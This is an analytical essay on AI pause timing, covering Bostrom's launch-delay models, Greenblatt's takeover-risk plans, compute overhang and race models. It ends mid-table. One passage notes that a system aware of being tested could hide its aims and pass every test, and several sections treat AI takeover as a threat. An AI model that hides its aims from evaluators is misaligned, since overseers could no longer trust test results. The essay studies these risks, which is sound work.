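In the two right-hand columns, people die no faster during the pause than after a successful launch. They still don't wait forever, because they discount the future by 3 percent a year and expect life after launch to be twice as good. Halving the discount rate to 1.5 percent makes a big difference only when the starting risk is very high.

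As in the simpler model, the 2.5 percent death rate is too high for the near future, since even doubling the present rate of 0.75 percent would give only 1.5 percent. If transformative AI arrives in the next few years, the best pause for people now alive is therefore between the second and third columns of results, probably closer to the third. With a starting risk of 50 percent, that pause could be several years instead of 16 months.

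### Letting test results decide

A fixed pause makes sense only if people know how dangerous the system is. In Bostrom's last model, researchers don't know the starting risk, which is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent, and have to find it out by testing. They run a new test each time safety work has cut the risk by another 20 percent. The probability that the system fails a test equals its risk at that moment.

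After each test, researchers use Bayes' rule to update the seven probabilities. They multiply the probability of each possible risk level p by 1 − p after a pass or by p after a fail, then rescale the probabilities to add up to one. If AGI were available today, the average risk would start at 50 percent, and safety work would lower it to 40 percent by the first test, about two months later. A pass would then lower the researchers' estimate to 24 percent, and a fail would raise it to 64 percent.

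These tests can separate a terrible system from one that isn't obviously terrible, but they can't reliably distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent risk. They are also infrequent. If stage 2c goes at 5 percent a year, the second test comes after about seven months and the third after about 20.

Bostrom compares the best policy with tests to the best fixed pause without tests. The table assumes that risk falls by 5 percent a year in Phase 1 and stage 2c.

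| AGI available in | Average pause, no tests | Average pause, with tests | Launch risk, no tests | Launch risk, with tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 3.9 years | 5.1 years | 22.9% | 20.6% |
| 5 years | 1.3 years | 3.2 years | 20.2% | 17.3% |
| 10 years | 1.3 years | 2.1 years | 15.7% | 14.8% |
| 20 years | 1.3 years | 0.9 years | 9.4% | 9.6% |

Tests shorten the delay for low-risk systems and lengthen it for high-risk ones, an effect that the averages mostly obscure. If AGI were available today, launch with testing would come after an average of 1.4 years if the starting risk were really 1 percent, and 8.9 years if it were really 99 percent. Without tests, the pause would be 3.9 years in either case.

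Testing can lead to earlier and riskier launches. If AGI were available today and stage 2c lowered risk by 10 percent a year instead of 5, tests would shorten the average pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raise the average launch risk from 15.4 to 16.9 percent. People would still be better off, because they would stop delaying the launch of systems that kept passing the tests.

The gain in expected utility is at most 3.6 percent across the eight scenarios, and close to zero when AGI is 20 years away. Bostrom says the gain is small partly because the tests are rare and insensitive, and adds that researchers could also learn from real tests what to work on next.

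However, the model assumes that dangerous systems fail tests at a rate that matches their risk. A system that understood it was being tested and hid its aims might pass every time, and the tests would then lead researchers to launch sooner. Tests also don't help if the people in charge would launch whatever the results.

### What other estimates imply

Few people have put numbers on the value of extra time near AGI. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, is one of them. His *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025) describes five situations that differ in political will and therefore in how much time people have for safety work. The abstract gives a takeover risk of 7 percent in the best situation and 75 percent in the worst. A table posted by Charbel Raphael on the Alignment Forum gives the risks for the other three and how likely each of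 the five situations is.

| Plan | Who acts | Time for safety work | Risk of AI takeover | Probability of the situation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Many governments, cooperating closely | 10 years | 7% | 5% |
| B | The US government | 1–3 years | 13% | 10% |
| C | The leading AI company | 2–9 months | 20% | 25% |
| D | A small team within a company | Very little | 45% | 45% |
| E | Almost nobody | Almost none | 75% | 15% |

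At the midpoint of each range, Plan B gives researchers about a year and a half more than Plan C, and takeover risk falls from 20 to 13 percent, a relative fall of about 24 percent a year. Plan A adds another eight years and lowers the risk to 7 percent, or about 7 percent a year. These rates are close to the 25 percent in stage 2b and the 5 to 10 percent in stage 2c.

The match is weaker evidence than it looks. Both sets of numbers are judgements by people who know each other's field well, and the plans differ in more than time. A world that managed ten years of close cooperation would probably also have better security and more careful companies, which would account for some of the fall in risk.

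The biggest improvement in the table comes from making a serious effort. Turning every Plan D into a Plan C would lower the overall probability of takeover from 38 to 27 percent. Turning every Plan C into a Plan B would lower it by less than 2 percentage points.

Both sets of estimates suggest that safety work slows down after the first year or two. People recommend such different pauses for other reasons, and much of the disagreement is about whose survival counts. *AI 2040*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project presents as a recommendation, has governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. On the multiphase schedule, a decade is too long for most people now alive, but it would be too short for humanity if AGI came today.

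How much AI can help with safety research is also uncertain. *Distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap*, a 2026 summary of draft plans by Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen, estimates that AI becomes very useful for safety work roughly when it triples the effective labour in AI research. Even if tripled labour tripled the rate of safety progress, a fall of 5 percent a year would become a fall of only about 14 percent. Reaching 25 percent would take almost six times the original rate of progress, and 70 percent would take 23 times. So either AI has to help far more than that, or most of the windfall has to come from having the real system to study.

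The 2026 measurements of AI-assisted research mostly concern coding and other tasks with clear answers, so they don't settle this. Some safety research is conceptual and hard to check, and according to the roadmap, AI could be comparatively bad at it. If so, AI might speed up capability research enormously before it could take over safety research, and much of the best time for a pause would come after the first AGI.

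The roadmap still recommends waiting for strong AI before pausing. In its scenario, a responsible company has a lead of 1 to 12 months and uses most of it to slow down once its AI can take over both AI research and safety research. The later the company slows down, the more safety work it gets from each month. This assumes the company can keep its models under control until then.

The roadmap also describes cases for slowing down sooner:

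- The company may be unable to control AI that strong, so getting there would itself be too dangerous.
- Its lead may be so large that it can afford an earlier pause and still have enough time later.
- Its foreign rivals may depend mainly on stolen models and algorithms, so that they slow down when it does.

Greenblatt and Larsen expect that a pause will eventually stop becoming more productive as AI gets smarter, because people's ability to understand the research will hold it back. They also say that misaligned takeover is "arguably the most likely outcome" of this plan. That is hard to reconcile with the 20 percent for Plan C, even allowing for a second author and slightly different assumptions, which is a reason to treat these figures as rough.

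### If nobody can hold AGI back

All of this assumes that someone can build AGI and then wait to launch it. Bostrom grants that it is unclear which developer is ahead, and that any lead is only a few months. On the multiphase schedule, a two-month pause would lower launch risk by 18 percent and a nine-month pause by 39 percent, so even a developer with a small lead could usefully reduce the risk if it used that lead to pause.

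But Greenblatt and Larsen guess that AI companies will in practice scale up too quickly and not stop where they should. Control would then pass to AI by default, as people became too slow to follow what was happening.

Without a deliberate pause, the length of the gap between AGI and superintelligence determines how much of the valuable period researchers get. The next table assumes that AGI arrives in two years, that launch risk today is 20 percent, and that the relevant launch is that of superintelligence at the end of the gap. It also assumes that safety work lowers the risk by 5 percent a year before AGI and at the rates in the multiphase schedule afterwards.

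| Gap | Launch risk with no delay | Reduction from an extra year before AGI | Reduction from an extra year after AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 0.9 points | 7.8 points |
| 3 months | 13% | 0.7 points | 3.8 points |
| 1 year | 10% | 0.5 points | 1.2 points |
| 15 years | 6% | 0.3 points | 0.1 points |

An extra year after AGI is worth several times as much as an extra year before it if the gap is short. If the gap is 15 years, the extra year is worth more before AGI, because researchers get the windfall without anyone having to pause and have run out of easy problems by the end. If AGI is 20 years away instead of two, every figure in the table falls by about 60 percent, but the pattern stays the same.

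If the gap between AGI and superintelligence is long, the table may undervalue the final year. Superintelligence in 2043 could be very different from the AGI of 2028, and researchers might make rapid progress a second time when they could first study it. Then a pause just before superintelligence would again be worth more than one before AGI.

The table probably understates launch risk for a short gap. Its figures depend on researchers using every month as well as they would in a pause, but a company racing through the gap would want its best staff and most of its chips for capability research, and it might replace each model before anyone had finished studying it. If no useful safety work happened in those months, launch risk would stay at 18 percent, the same as with no gap. The 7.8-point reduction would then be unattainable, and the only delay available would be the early one, which lowers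 risk by 0.9 points per year.

An early delay can still be worthwhile. With a launch risk of 18 percent and a background risk of 0.1 percent a year, humanity gains from a first year of delay if safety work lowers launch risk by more than about half a percent a year. With the present death rate of 0.75 percent and no discounting, people now alive also gain, because waiting helps them whenever launch risk is above about 12 percent. At the 2.5 percent rate, they would be better off launching.

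People who expect a short gap need to judge whether anyone will be able to stop once AGI exists. If they are confident that someone will, they should be reluctant to use up political support on a delay now. They should want the delay now if they are confident that nobody will, even though each year of it achieves much less than a year of delay after AGI would.

Most people will think a later pause is possible but not certain. Suppose there is an even chance that someone manages a 16-month pause after AGI arrives. A year's delay today would then lower the expected launch risk as long as the chance of that later pause stayed above about 42 percent. Bostrom worries that people who see an early pause achieve nothing will be less willing to pause again, and a drop of 8 percentage points, enough to cancel the benefit, seems plausible. An early delay could also shorten the later pause if unused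 computing power built up in the meantime.

A pause can also be hard to end. Bostrom compares a decision-maker on launch day to a swimmer who plans to go in, balks at the cold water, and could put it off every day. Even if each group in charge would keep to its own plans, a new group might take over before each launch date and have its own reasons to wait. Competition would probably prevent this, so the risk of an endless pause is greatest with a single dominant developer or an international body, which are also best able to use the months after AGI arrives.

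## Whether moving faster now makes the later transition slower

Some people favour moving faster now because they think time near AGI is the most valuable. If chips and ideas accumulate while developers hold back, AI could improve very quickly once developers speed up again, and a year of delay now would shorten the later transition by months. People who want a slow takeoff might then do best to reach AGI early.

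### OpenAI's argument

In February 2023, Altman wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that many people at OpenAI considered short timelines and a slow takeoff the safest combination. He thought a slow takeoff was more likely if AGI came soon, because developers would find it easier to coordinate and there would be less unused computing power, or "compute overhang". But he expected the last stages of takeoff to be fast and thought developers might have to slow down together at critical moments. He also supported an eventual agreement to limit how quickly the computing power behind new models grows.

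Hadshar and Lintz, neither of whom worked at OpenAI, set out the strongest version of the case they could in *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*. It has four premises:

- A slow, continuous takeoff is safer than a fast one with sudden jumps.
- Takeoff is more likely to be slow and continuous if AGI comes early.
- Time during takeoff is worth more than time before it.
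- People can get through an early, slow takeoff safely.

One reason for the first premise is that developers hope to use each generation of models to help align the next, which is easier if the steps between generations are small. Hadshar and Lintz say they understand the fourth premise least, because it depends on how hard alignment is.

The case for speed depends on the second premise, that a late AGI makes a slow takeoff harder to get. Hadshar and Lintz grant that if the takeoff were equally slow either way, a late AGI would be safer than an early one, since people would also have more time beforehand. They support the premise partly on the grounds that rivals may become more numerous and less cautious, and partly on the grounds of computing power overhang. If overhang is dangerous enough, they suggest, the leading developer might do well to use it up on purpose, especially if that brings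 AGI only slightly closer. Neither fully accepted the argument.

### Two kinds of overhang

One commenter on Altman's text couldn't see why an early AGI would mean less overhang, since a lot of computing power must still be available if AGI comes before companies have spent all they could on training. Another replied that Altman probably meant that after a ten-year delay, chips might be so good that AGI could run on a small cluster or even a laptop.

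Both points are right, but they concern different overhangs. A training overhang is the stock of chips that a developer could add to its training runs but hasn't. A takeoff overhang is the spare chips and efficiency gains that become available to AGI once it exists.

Reaching AGI earlier can increase the training overhang while reducing the number of spare chips at takeoff. Suppose AGI depends on a single insight that might come in 2028 or 2034. Running one copy takes ten chips in either case, and the world's chip supply doubles every 18 months.

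| | AGI in 2028 | AGI in 2034 |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips in the world | 50 million | 800 million |
| Chips the leading developer trains on | 5 million | 400 million |
| How much larger its training runs could get | 10 times | 2 times |
| Copies of AGI the world's chips could run | 5 million | 80 million |

In 2028, the developer uses only a small share of the world's chips, so it could still scale up tenfold. But if AGI does the research that improves AI, the number of AGI copies probably matters more, and that number is 16 times higher in 2034 than in 2028.

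Building AGI early may not reduce every part of the takeoff overhang. An early AGI would probably run on less efficient software, leaving AI researchers more to improve during takeoff.

### What happens when a pause ends

Suppose the leading developer trains on all the chips it can get. It has 1 unit today, and its supply doubles every year. Models become really useful for safety research at a training run of 5 units, AGI takes 10, and superintelligence takes 100. After the first year, governments cap training runs at 2 units for three years.

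| | Jump when the cap ends | AGI arrives after | Time between 5 and 10 units | AGI to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | None | 3.3 years | 12 months | 3.3 years |
| Pause, chip supply keeps doubling | 8-fold | 4.0 years | None | 2.6 years |
| Pause, chip supply grows half as fast | 2.8-fold | 4.8 years | 10 months | 3.3 years |
| Pause, chip supply frozen | None | 6.3 years | 12 months | 3.3 years |
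| Pause, chip supply keeps doubling, cap rises gradually afterwards | None | 6.3 years | 12 months | 3.3 years |

The second row shows the outcome Altman warns about. A three-year pause delays AGI by only eight months and doesn't delay superintelligence at all. Researchers also skip the models just below AGI, because the first training run after the pause goes straight from 2 units to 16.

The other rows show that delay alone doesn't cause the jump. A pause speeds up takeoff only if something that AI needs keeps accumulating. A commenter on *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy* (2024) gives the example of everyone on Earth hibernating for 20 years. AGI would come 20 years later, but takeoff would be just as fast, because nobody would have made chips in the meantime.

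In the last row, governments avoid the jump without limiting chip production by letting the cap double every year after the pause instead of abolishing it. But for as long as the cap lasts, developers would be able to train with eight times as much compute as the law allows, and anyone who broke the rule would get the full jump. So a pause that doesn't limit chip production needs strong enforcement even after it ends.

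Developers would need time to learn to use eight times as many chips, which would make the jump smaller than in the example. But the example also ignores better algorithms. If researchers kept improving algorithms on small models during the pause, the first large run afterwards would benefit from those improvements too, making the jump larger.

### Early because AGI is easy, or because companies spend more

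If early AGI goes with a slow takeoff, it may seem to follow that companies should invest more to get there early. An informal model from the 2023 debate about pausing AI suggests that this could backfire. It treats capability as a sum of logarithms:

capability = log(investment) + log(hardware efficiency) + log(software efficiency)

Takeoff starts when this sum reaches a fixed threshold, and each term has a limit, so using up more of one overhang before takeoff leaves more of the others. Suppose AGI requires ten more factors of ten, and software can supply ten in total. If investment supplies three, hardware three and software four, six factors of ten in software improvement remain for takeoff. If companies spend a hundred times as much, investment supplies five and AGI arrives sooner. By then hardware might have supplied only two and software three, which would leave seven factors of ten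 in software improvement for takeoff.

The software improvements still to be made affect takeoff speed most, because AI can improve software much faster than anyone can build factories. Heavy investment also provides more AI researchers to make those improvements. A developer that spends 100 times as much on training typically trains a model 10 times as large on 10 times as much data. The chips used for training can then run about 10 times as many copies.

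In the model, using up the investment overhang three times as fast before takeoff raises takeoff's peak speed from 24 to 52 factors of ten a year, or from one factor of ten every 15 days to one a week. Without the extra copies, the peak speed rises only from 25.5 to 28. Many of the parameters are arbitrary, so the direction of the change is more meaningful than its size. Pausing software research has a similar effect to investing more, because it also leaves more software improvement for takeoff.

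If timelines are long, early investment doesn't change the speed of takeoff, because companies would reach their maximum spending before takeoff anyway. It does give researchers more time with capable models. One critic points out that the model holds the investment overhang fixed, though it grows as the world makes more AI chips. Spending sooner gives the overhang less time to grow, so the model may overestimate the harm of moving faster.

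The same model still implies that takeoff tends to be slower when AGI comes early. If AGI turns out to need only a modest training run, it will come early, and the developer will have fewer chips to run copies on. But a developer that brings the date forward by spending more will have more chips. In the same way, patients who leave hospital early tend to be healthier than those who stay, but sending a patient home early doesn't make them healthier. Evidence that AGI is near could therefore be good news, because it suggests a slower takeoff, even if hurrying towards AGI makes takeoff faster.

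Even the correlation is in doubt, because Cotra and Forethought both expect slow takeoffs to go with late arrivals.

### How much time an early push gives back

Paul Christiano makes a broader version of the argument in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to behave in ways that people rate highly. Christiano helped develop it at OpenAI, and some safety researchers objected that it made AI more profitable and so sped up progress.

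Christiano replied that without RLHF people would have underestimated AI for longer, and progress would have been more abrupt once they noticed. Slowing the growth of training runs has a similar drawback, because companies that start from a low level of spending can later increase it faster. He would therefore prefer transformative AI to arrive when a training run costs $10 billion rather than $1 billion. He thought these effects cancelled most of the benefit of slowing progress by avoiding RLHF.

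In a comment that a reader of Altman's text quoted, Christiano also put rough numbers on the trade. If an early push loses a year now but gives back half a year later, it breaks even when later years are twice as valuable. More generally, let f be the fraction of the lost time that comes back, and v the value of later time relative to time now. The push is worthwhile if

f · v > 1

A commenter on Hadshar and Lintz's post reached the same value of f through different reasoning. The commenter guessed that better algorithms matter about as much as better chips, and so estimated that a pause gains six months now but loses three months later.

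Christiano thought v was high, because most safety work at the time was worth less than a tenth as much as work done closer to a catastrophe. But he did not favour acceleration even in 2023. He thought faster progress had probably been good until about 2020, when OpenAI released GPT-3, and probably bad since then.

That is roughly what the formula predicts. As AGI approaches, the present becomes part of the period near AGI, so v falls towards 1. If later time is worth only 1.2 times as much as time now, a push that removes a year now has to add at least ten months later to be worthwhile. Someone who expects AGI in 2028 therefore has much less reason to accept the argument today than they had in 2020.

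Critics also doubt that f is as high as a half. If AI progress is simply exponential, a push that adds one year of progress brings every later milestone forward by exactly a year, so f is zero. It is above zero only if something the push doesn't speed up, such as chip production or the training of new researchers, delays AI later. One preliminary look at data on AI and other technologies found no sign that progress slows after a large advance.

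An early push can also attract money that keeps progress fast. A commenter on Christiano's post estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as about $10 billion of research investment, and credited most of its success to RLHF. Christiano replied that people had been underestimating language models and would soon have realized it anyway, probably when OpenAI released GPT-4. If he is right, ChatGPT brought the investment forward by months, but if the commenter is right, some of it would otherwise have come much later. In that case, less of the early speedup would be offset by slower progress later.

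### What a developer can choose

Companies can influence the arrival date, but the technology largely determines how fast takeoff will be. The commenter who raised this objection to Hadshar and Lintz nevertheless favoured acceleration as a gamble, and described two possible worlds:

| | Survival without acceleration | Survival with acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff, hard alignment | 1% | 0% |
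| Overhangs matter, alignment is merely tricky | 5% | 50% |

If the two worlds are equally likely, acceleration raises the chance of survival from 3 to 25 percent. On these numbers, it would be worthwhile even if the second world were only 3 percent likely. But this result depends almost entirely on the 45-point gain in the second world, and the commenter offers no evidence for that gain.

Altman's plans for chips made the argument harder to defend. In February 2024, the Wall Street Journal reported that he was in talks to raise up to $7 trillion to build more AI chips. According to *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy*, even 1 percent of that sum would nearly double the previous year's spending on chipmaking equipment. The post argues that more chips would bring AGI sooner and speed up takeoff. A commenter quotes Mowshowitz, who thought the plan invalidated OpenAI's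 whole justification for hurrying.

Making better use of existing chips can lengthen the gap between AGI and superintelligence, because it brings AGI forward without necessarily bringing superintelligence forward as much. Making more chips also brings AGI forward, but it shortens the gap. If the supply of chips quadrupled every year instead of doubling, AGI would arrive after 1.7 years instead of 3.3, and the gap would also shrink from 3.3 years to 1.7.

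Some commenters defended the plan. One argued that a steady flow of chips into AI clusters is much safer than a stockpile suddenly put to use, because developers see problems as they scale up. He added that new chips are so specialised for current models that they might not run a very different superintelligence. Another commenter replied that building more factories would also increase the supply of flexible chips. The defence partly answers the concern about a sudden jump before AGI, but it is weaker on the takeoff overhang, since chips that run models just short of AGI could presumably run AGI too.

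The post's author later noted that OpenAI had secured up to $1.5 trillion in compute deals in 2025. Altman's argument could still be sound even if he didn't act on it, but anyone who supported OpenAI moving fast because it would keep the overhang small no longer has that reason.

### What the growth in computing power implies

The world now has roughly 70 to 90 times as much AI computing power as in February 2023, when Altman made his argument, if growth has matched Epoch AI's estimates. Epoch estimated that total capacity had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, though its *Data Insights* give 2.6-fold for the most recent year. Any advantage in reaching AGI while chips were scarce has therefore mostly gone.

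However, growth in the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has slowed, from about sixfold in 2023 to about 2.5-fold a year since then. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown, but it isn't statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips.

The training overhang is still considerable but may not last long. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five best-resourced AI developers used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 percent. If the two companies started from 20 percent and quadrupled their computing power every year while the world's total tripled, their share would double in two and a half years. If the total grew only 2.6-fold a year, they would have more than 70 percent by the end of 2028. After that, they could hardly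 grow faster than chip production.

Few of these chips are idle. Rental prices rose by about 30 percent in early 2026, which suggests that customers were competing for them. Smaller AI developers use many of them, as do social media companies deciding what to show people. Some are not yet in use, because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts chips once they are delivered, and installing them takes time. But most of the overhang is chips doing other work, which a developer could rent or reassign. During a pause in training, AI companies could use their chips to serve customers and spend the revenue on more chips.

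The takeoff overhang is growing faster than the supply of chips. Epoch AI finds that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. If that pace continued, delaying AGI by a year would let the world run 4.6 times as many copies when AGI arrived. If research output rises with the square root of the number of copies, as in the informal model, research would start about twice as fast, and a one-year gap might shrink to six months.

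Whether that outweighs the extra year depends on how productive safety work is at each stage. The next table assumes that safety work lowers launch risk by 5 percent a year before AGI and on Bostrom's multiphase schedule afterwards. It shows how much a year's delay before AGI can shorten the gap and still be useful.

| Gap without the delay | Loss that cancels the benefit |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 2 weeks |
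| 1 year | 2 months |
| 15 years | 2.5 years |

If the gap is one year, losing six months of it would far outweigh the benefit of a year's delay. Suppose AGI is two years away and launch risk today is 20 percent. With no delay, launch risk at superintelligence would be 10.3 percent. A year's delay would lower it to 9.8 percent if the gap stayed the same, but raise it to 11.3 percent if the gap were halved. People who expect a short gap therefore have good reason to want any early pause to cover chip production too.

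These results assume that developers would use the months after AGI well. If they raced through that period instead, shortening it would do no harm, and an early delay would still help a little. The overhang argument against an early pause is therefore strongest for people who trust developers to slow down later.

The argument is weaker for a long gap. If takeoff takes 15 years because AI needs many more factories, a year of chip production during a delay might shorten takeoff by about a year, well below the 2.5 years that would cancel the benefit. The argument is also weaker if AGI is 20 years away. Chip sales can't keep growing 2.5-fold a year until 2046, because they would then be about 90 million times as large as today. Once growth has slowed, an extra year of waiting adds proportionally far fewer chips.

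Overhang therefore matters most when arrival is near and the gap is short, but in that case little time remains to trade. Altman's later essay *The Gentle Singularity*, which *Thanks For the Memos* discusses, states that "the takeoff has started". If so, hurrying now uses up the time during takeoff that his 2023 argument was meant to protect.

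## How rivals change the effect of slowing down

The calculations so far assume that one decision-maker can choose the launch date. But companies in at least two countries are building frontier AI, and a developer that slows down delays its own launch but not necessarily anyone else's. If a rival then launches first, the pause may have changed little except who launches and how carefully.

### A race in which safety costs speed

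*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams, so it doesn't mind who wins when e is 0 and thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

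Suppose two teams know each other's strength, the leader is ahead by 0.3, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8, its rival can win by going just below 0.5. Winning that way is worth almost 0.5 to the rival, while letting the leader win is worth only 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so the rival overtakes. If the leader chooses 0.6 instead, overtaking and staying behind are both worth 0.3, and the rival has no reason to cut corners. The leader therefore settles for a 40 percent risk of disaster, although it would take full precautions if it were alone. For a lead of Δ, the leader's safety level is

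s = Δ / e

up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 1, the same lead would allow a safety level of only 0.3, and the risk of disaster would be 70 percent.

The model calculates overall risk by drawing each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. The higher µ is, the more capability matters compared with cutting corners. The table uses the model's formulas with µ = 2.

| | Teams know nobody's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
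|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity both raise the risk of disaster. Surprisingly, so does teams' knowledge of their own and each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to cut corners that it would lack without that knowledge. But extra teams can lower the risk if skill matters much more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own capability, because then only weak teams cut corners, and the best of many teams is seldom weak.

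The percentages aren't forecasts, because the model assumes that a team without precautions is certain to cause a disaster and doesn't let teams negotiate. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought real developers knew almost nothing about where they stood in the race, since nobody knew how hard AI was or which approach would work. Public benchmarks now rank the leading AI systems, which by this reasoning makes the race more dangerous.

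### How the date and the gap change the game

If AGI is two years away, the teams are probably the companies already at the frontier, and they know roughly where they stand. If it is 20 years away, there may be more teams, and nobody knows which will lead. In the model, these two changes have opposite effects. Going from two teams that know everything to five that know nothing raises the risk from 42 to 60 percent when enmity is 1, but lowers it from 23 to 20 percent when enmity is 0.5. So a later date is not clearly better or worse for the race itself.

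A short gap has a clearer effect, because it can make a small lead decisive. In the earlier example of an intelligence explosion, software efficiency doubles ten times between AGI and superintelligence, and the first doubling takes four months. Suppose a rival with the same number of chips follows three months behind.

| r | Length of the gap | Leader's advantage in efficiency at the end |
|---|---|---|
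| 0.8 | 98 months | 1.1 times |
| 1.0 | 40 months | 1.7 times |
| 1.2 | 25 months | 4 times |
| 2.0 | 13 months | 64 times |

A leader that expects the scenario in the last row has a lot to gain by staying ahead, and its rival has a lot to fear if it does. But takeoff would also be hardest to control in that scenario, so racing becomes more dangerous as well as more rewarding.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models the choice as a game between two states. Each state either pauses, which the model treats as completely safe, or races, which carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. If there is no catastrophe, winning is worth 1 and losing is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If there is a catastrophe, each state loses C.

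A simplified version shows how the reward and the danger interact. Suppose the two states are equally capable, and a state that races while the other pauses is sure to win. Let q be the risk of catastrophe from racing. A state that keeps to a mutual pause can expect 1 − W/2, and one that breaks it can expect (1 − q) − qC. The pause is therefore stable if

C > W / (2q) − 1

If the winner takes everything (a winner's advantage of 1) and the risk is 15 percent, C has to be above 2.3. If a long gap would mean a winner's advantage of 0.3 and a risk of 5 percent, the threshold is almost the same, at 2.0. A short gap makes a pause much harder to keep only if governments notice the larger reward but not the added danger. They would then perceive a winner's advantage of 1 and a risk of 5 percent, and C would have to be above 9.

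Even when a mutual pause is stable, a state that expects its rival to race will race too, because pausing would give up the chance to win without removing the danger. If one state is ahead, it may pause because it fears catastrophe, while the laggard sees a small chance to overtake and keeps going. Roussel and colleagues find that racing is most tempting when the states are nearly equal in capability, and that a pause is easier to sustain when states are less sure that anyone can build superintelligence. That uncertainty will probably be smaller when AGI is two years away than when it is 20.

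### Who might lead in 2027, 2035 and 2045

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research. Its two authors separately estimated, among other things, the chance that a country gains a decisive strategic advantage, an advantage large enough to let it dominate every other country.

| | By end of 2027 | By end of 2035 | By end of 2045 |
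|---|---|---|---|
| Likely leader | A leading US company of today | Probably the US, perhaps through a new company or a government project | The US or China, about equally |
| Takeoff | Fast, mostly through software | Slower | Probably slower still |
| US gets to AGI before China | 95% | 80% | 50% |
| US gains a decisive advantage | 85% | 55% | 35% |
| China gains a decisive advantage | 10% | 30% | 50% |
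| Value of the future without AI takeover, first author | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| The same, second author | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

The last two rows are rough chances of a nearly ideal future, given that AI doesn't take over. (The first author's factors for 2045 multiply to 0.16, so 0.14 is probably a slip.) Both authors rate 2035 highest. In 2027, a fast takeoff makes it easier for a few people to seize power. The first author puts the risk of a coup in a dominant United States at 22 percent in 2027 and 7 percent in 2045. By 2045 the larger worry is a dominant China, where both authors put the chance of extreme concentration of power at about 50 percent.

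Forethought also expects a later date to lower the risk of AI takeover, because safety researchers would know more and takeoff would be slower. But a later date could raise the risk if the kind of AI built then lacked the detailed understanding of human values that today's models acquire from human writing.

The note was written to help people decide where their work matters most. It concludes that efforts to prevent takeover have the most leverage if AGI is 2 to 10 years away, and efforts to improve the world afterwards if it is more than 10 years away. The note calls several of its numbers "illegible guesses" and says its authors might have rated 2027 highest on another day.

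These estimates are weak evidence for or against a deliberate delay. Takeoff is slower in the later scenarios largely because AI research is harder in those scenarios. A pause that moved the date from 2027 to 2035 would give China time to catch up, but it wouldn't make AI research harder.

### How large the leads are in 2026

The leading American companies are very close in capability. Relative to the frontier trend in Epoch AI's capability index since 2024, OpenAI has ranged from 1.6 months ahead to 5.7 months behind, and Google DeepMind from 0.6 months ahead to 7.2 months behind.

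China's best models are now close to the best American ones and ahead of some others. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports October scores from the independent tester Artificial Analysis. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 55, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which both scored 53. Stanford's AI Index put the best American and Chinese models 2.7 percent apart in the spring (Caixin Global, 2026).

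Other measures give the lag in months. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counts how many days open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, took to match earlier frontier scores. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks, some of which have private questions.

| Who is behind | Source | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese models, behind American ones | Epoch AI, since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
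| Open-weight models, behind closed ones | Epoch AI, since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model | Raschka, 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model | Raschka, 3 December 2026 | 177 days |
| Open-weight models, on public benchmarks | *How far behind are open models?* | 4–6 months |
| Open-weight models, on private benchmarks | *How far behind are open models?* | 8–10 months |

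The private benchmarks are probably the better guide, because developers can tune their models to public questions. Leaders may be further ahead than any public test shows, since companies don't release some of their strongest models. A reasonable estimate of the American lead over China is three to seven months, though it could be closer to ten.

Faster progress also shortens a lead measured in months, even if the gap in capability stays the same. Epoch AI puts the gap between open-weight and closed models at 8 points on its index. At the usual rate of 14 points a year, that gap would equal a lag of seven months, but the measured lag is four months, which suggests that the frontier has recently been rising faster.

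### How long a leader could burn its lead

A leader that stops completely while its rival continues at the old pace can wait as long as its lead lasts. If it slows down instead, to a fraction f of its normal speed, a lead of L months lasts

L / (1 − f)

months. A lead of three months therefore allows three months at a standstill or six months at half speed. Either way, the leader ends up three months later than it would otherwise have been.

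The relevant lead is over the nearest rival that doesn't also slow down. The table shows what each group could achieve by pausing once AGI was available, assuming a launch risk of 20 percent at that point and Bostrom's multiphase schedule of safety progress.

| Who pauses | Nearest rival still going | Time available | Launch risk at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
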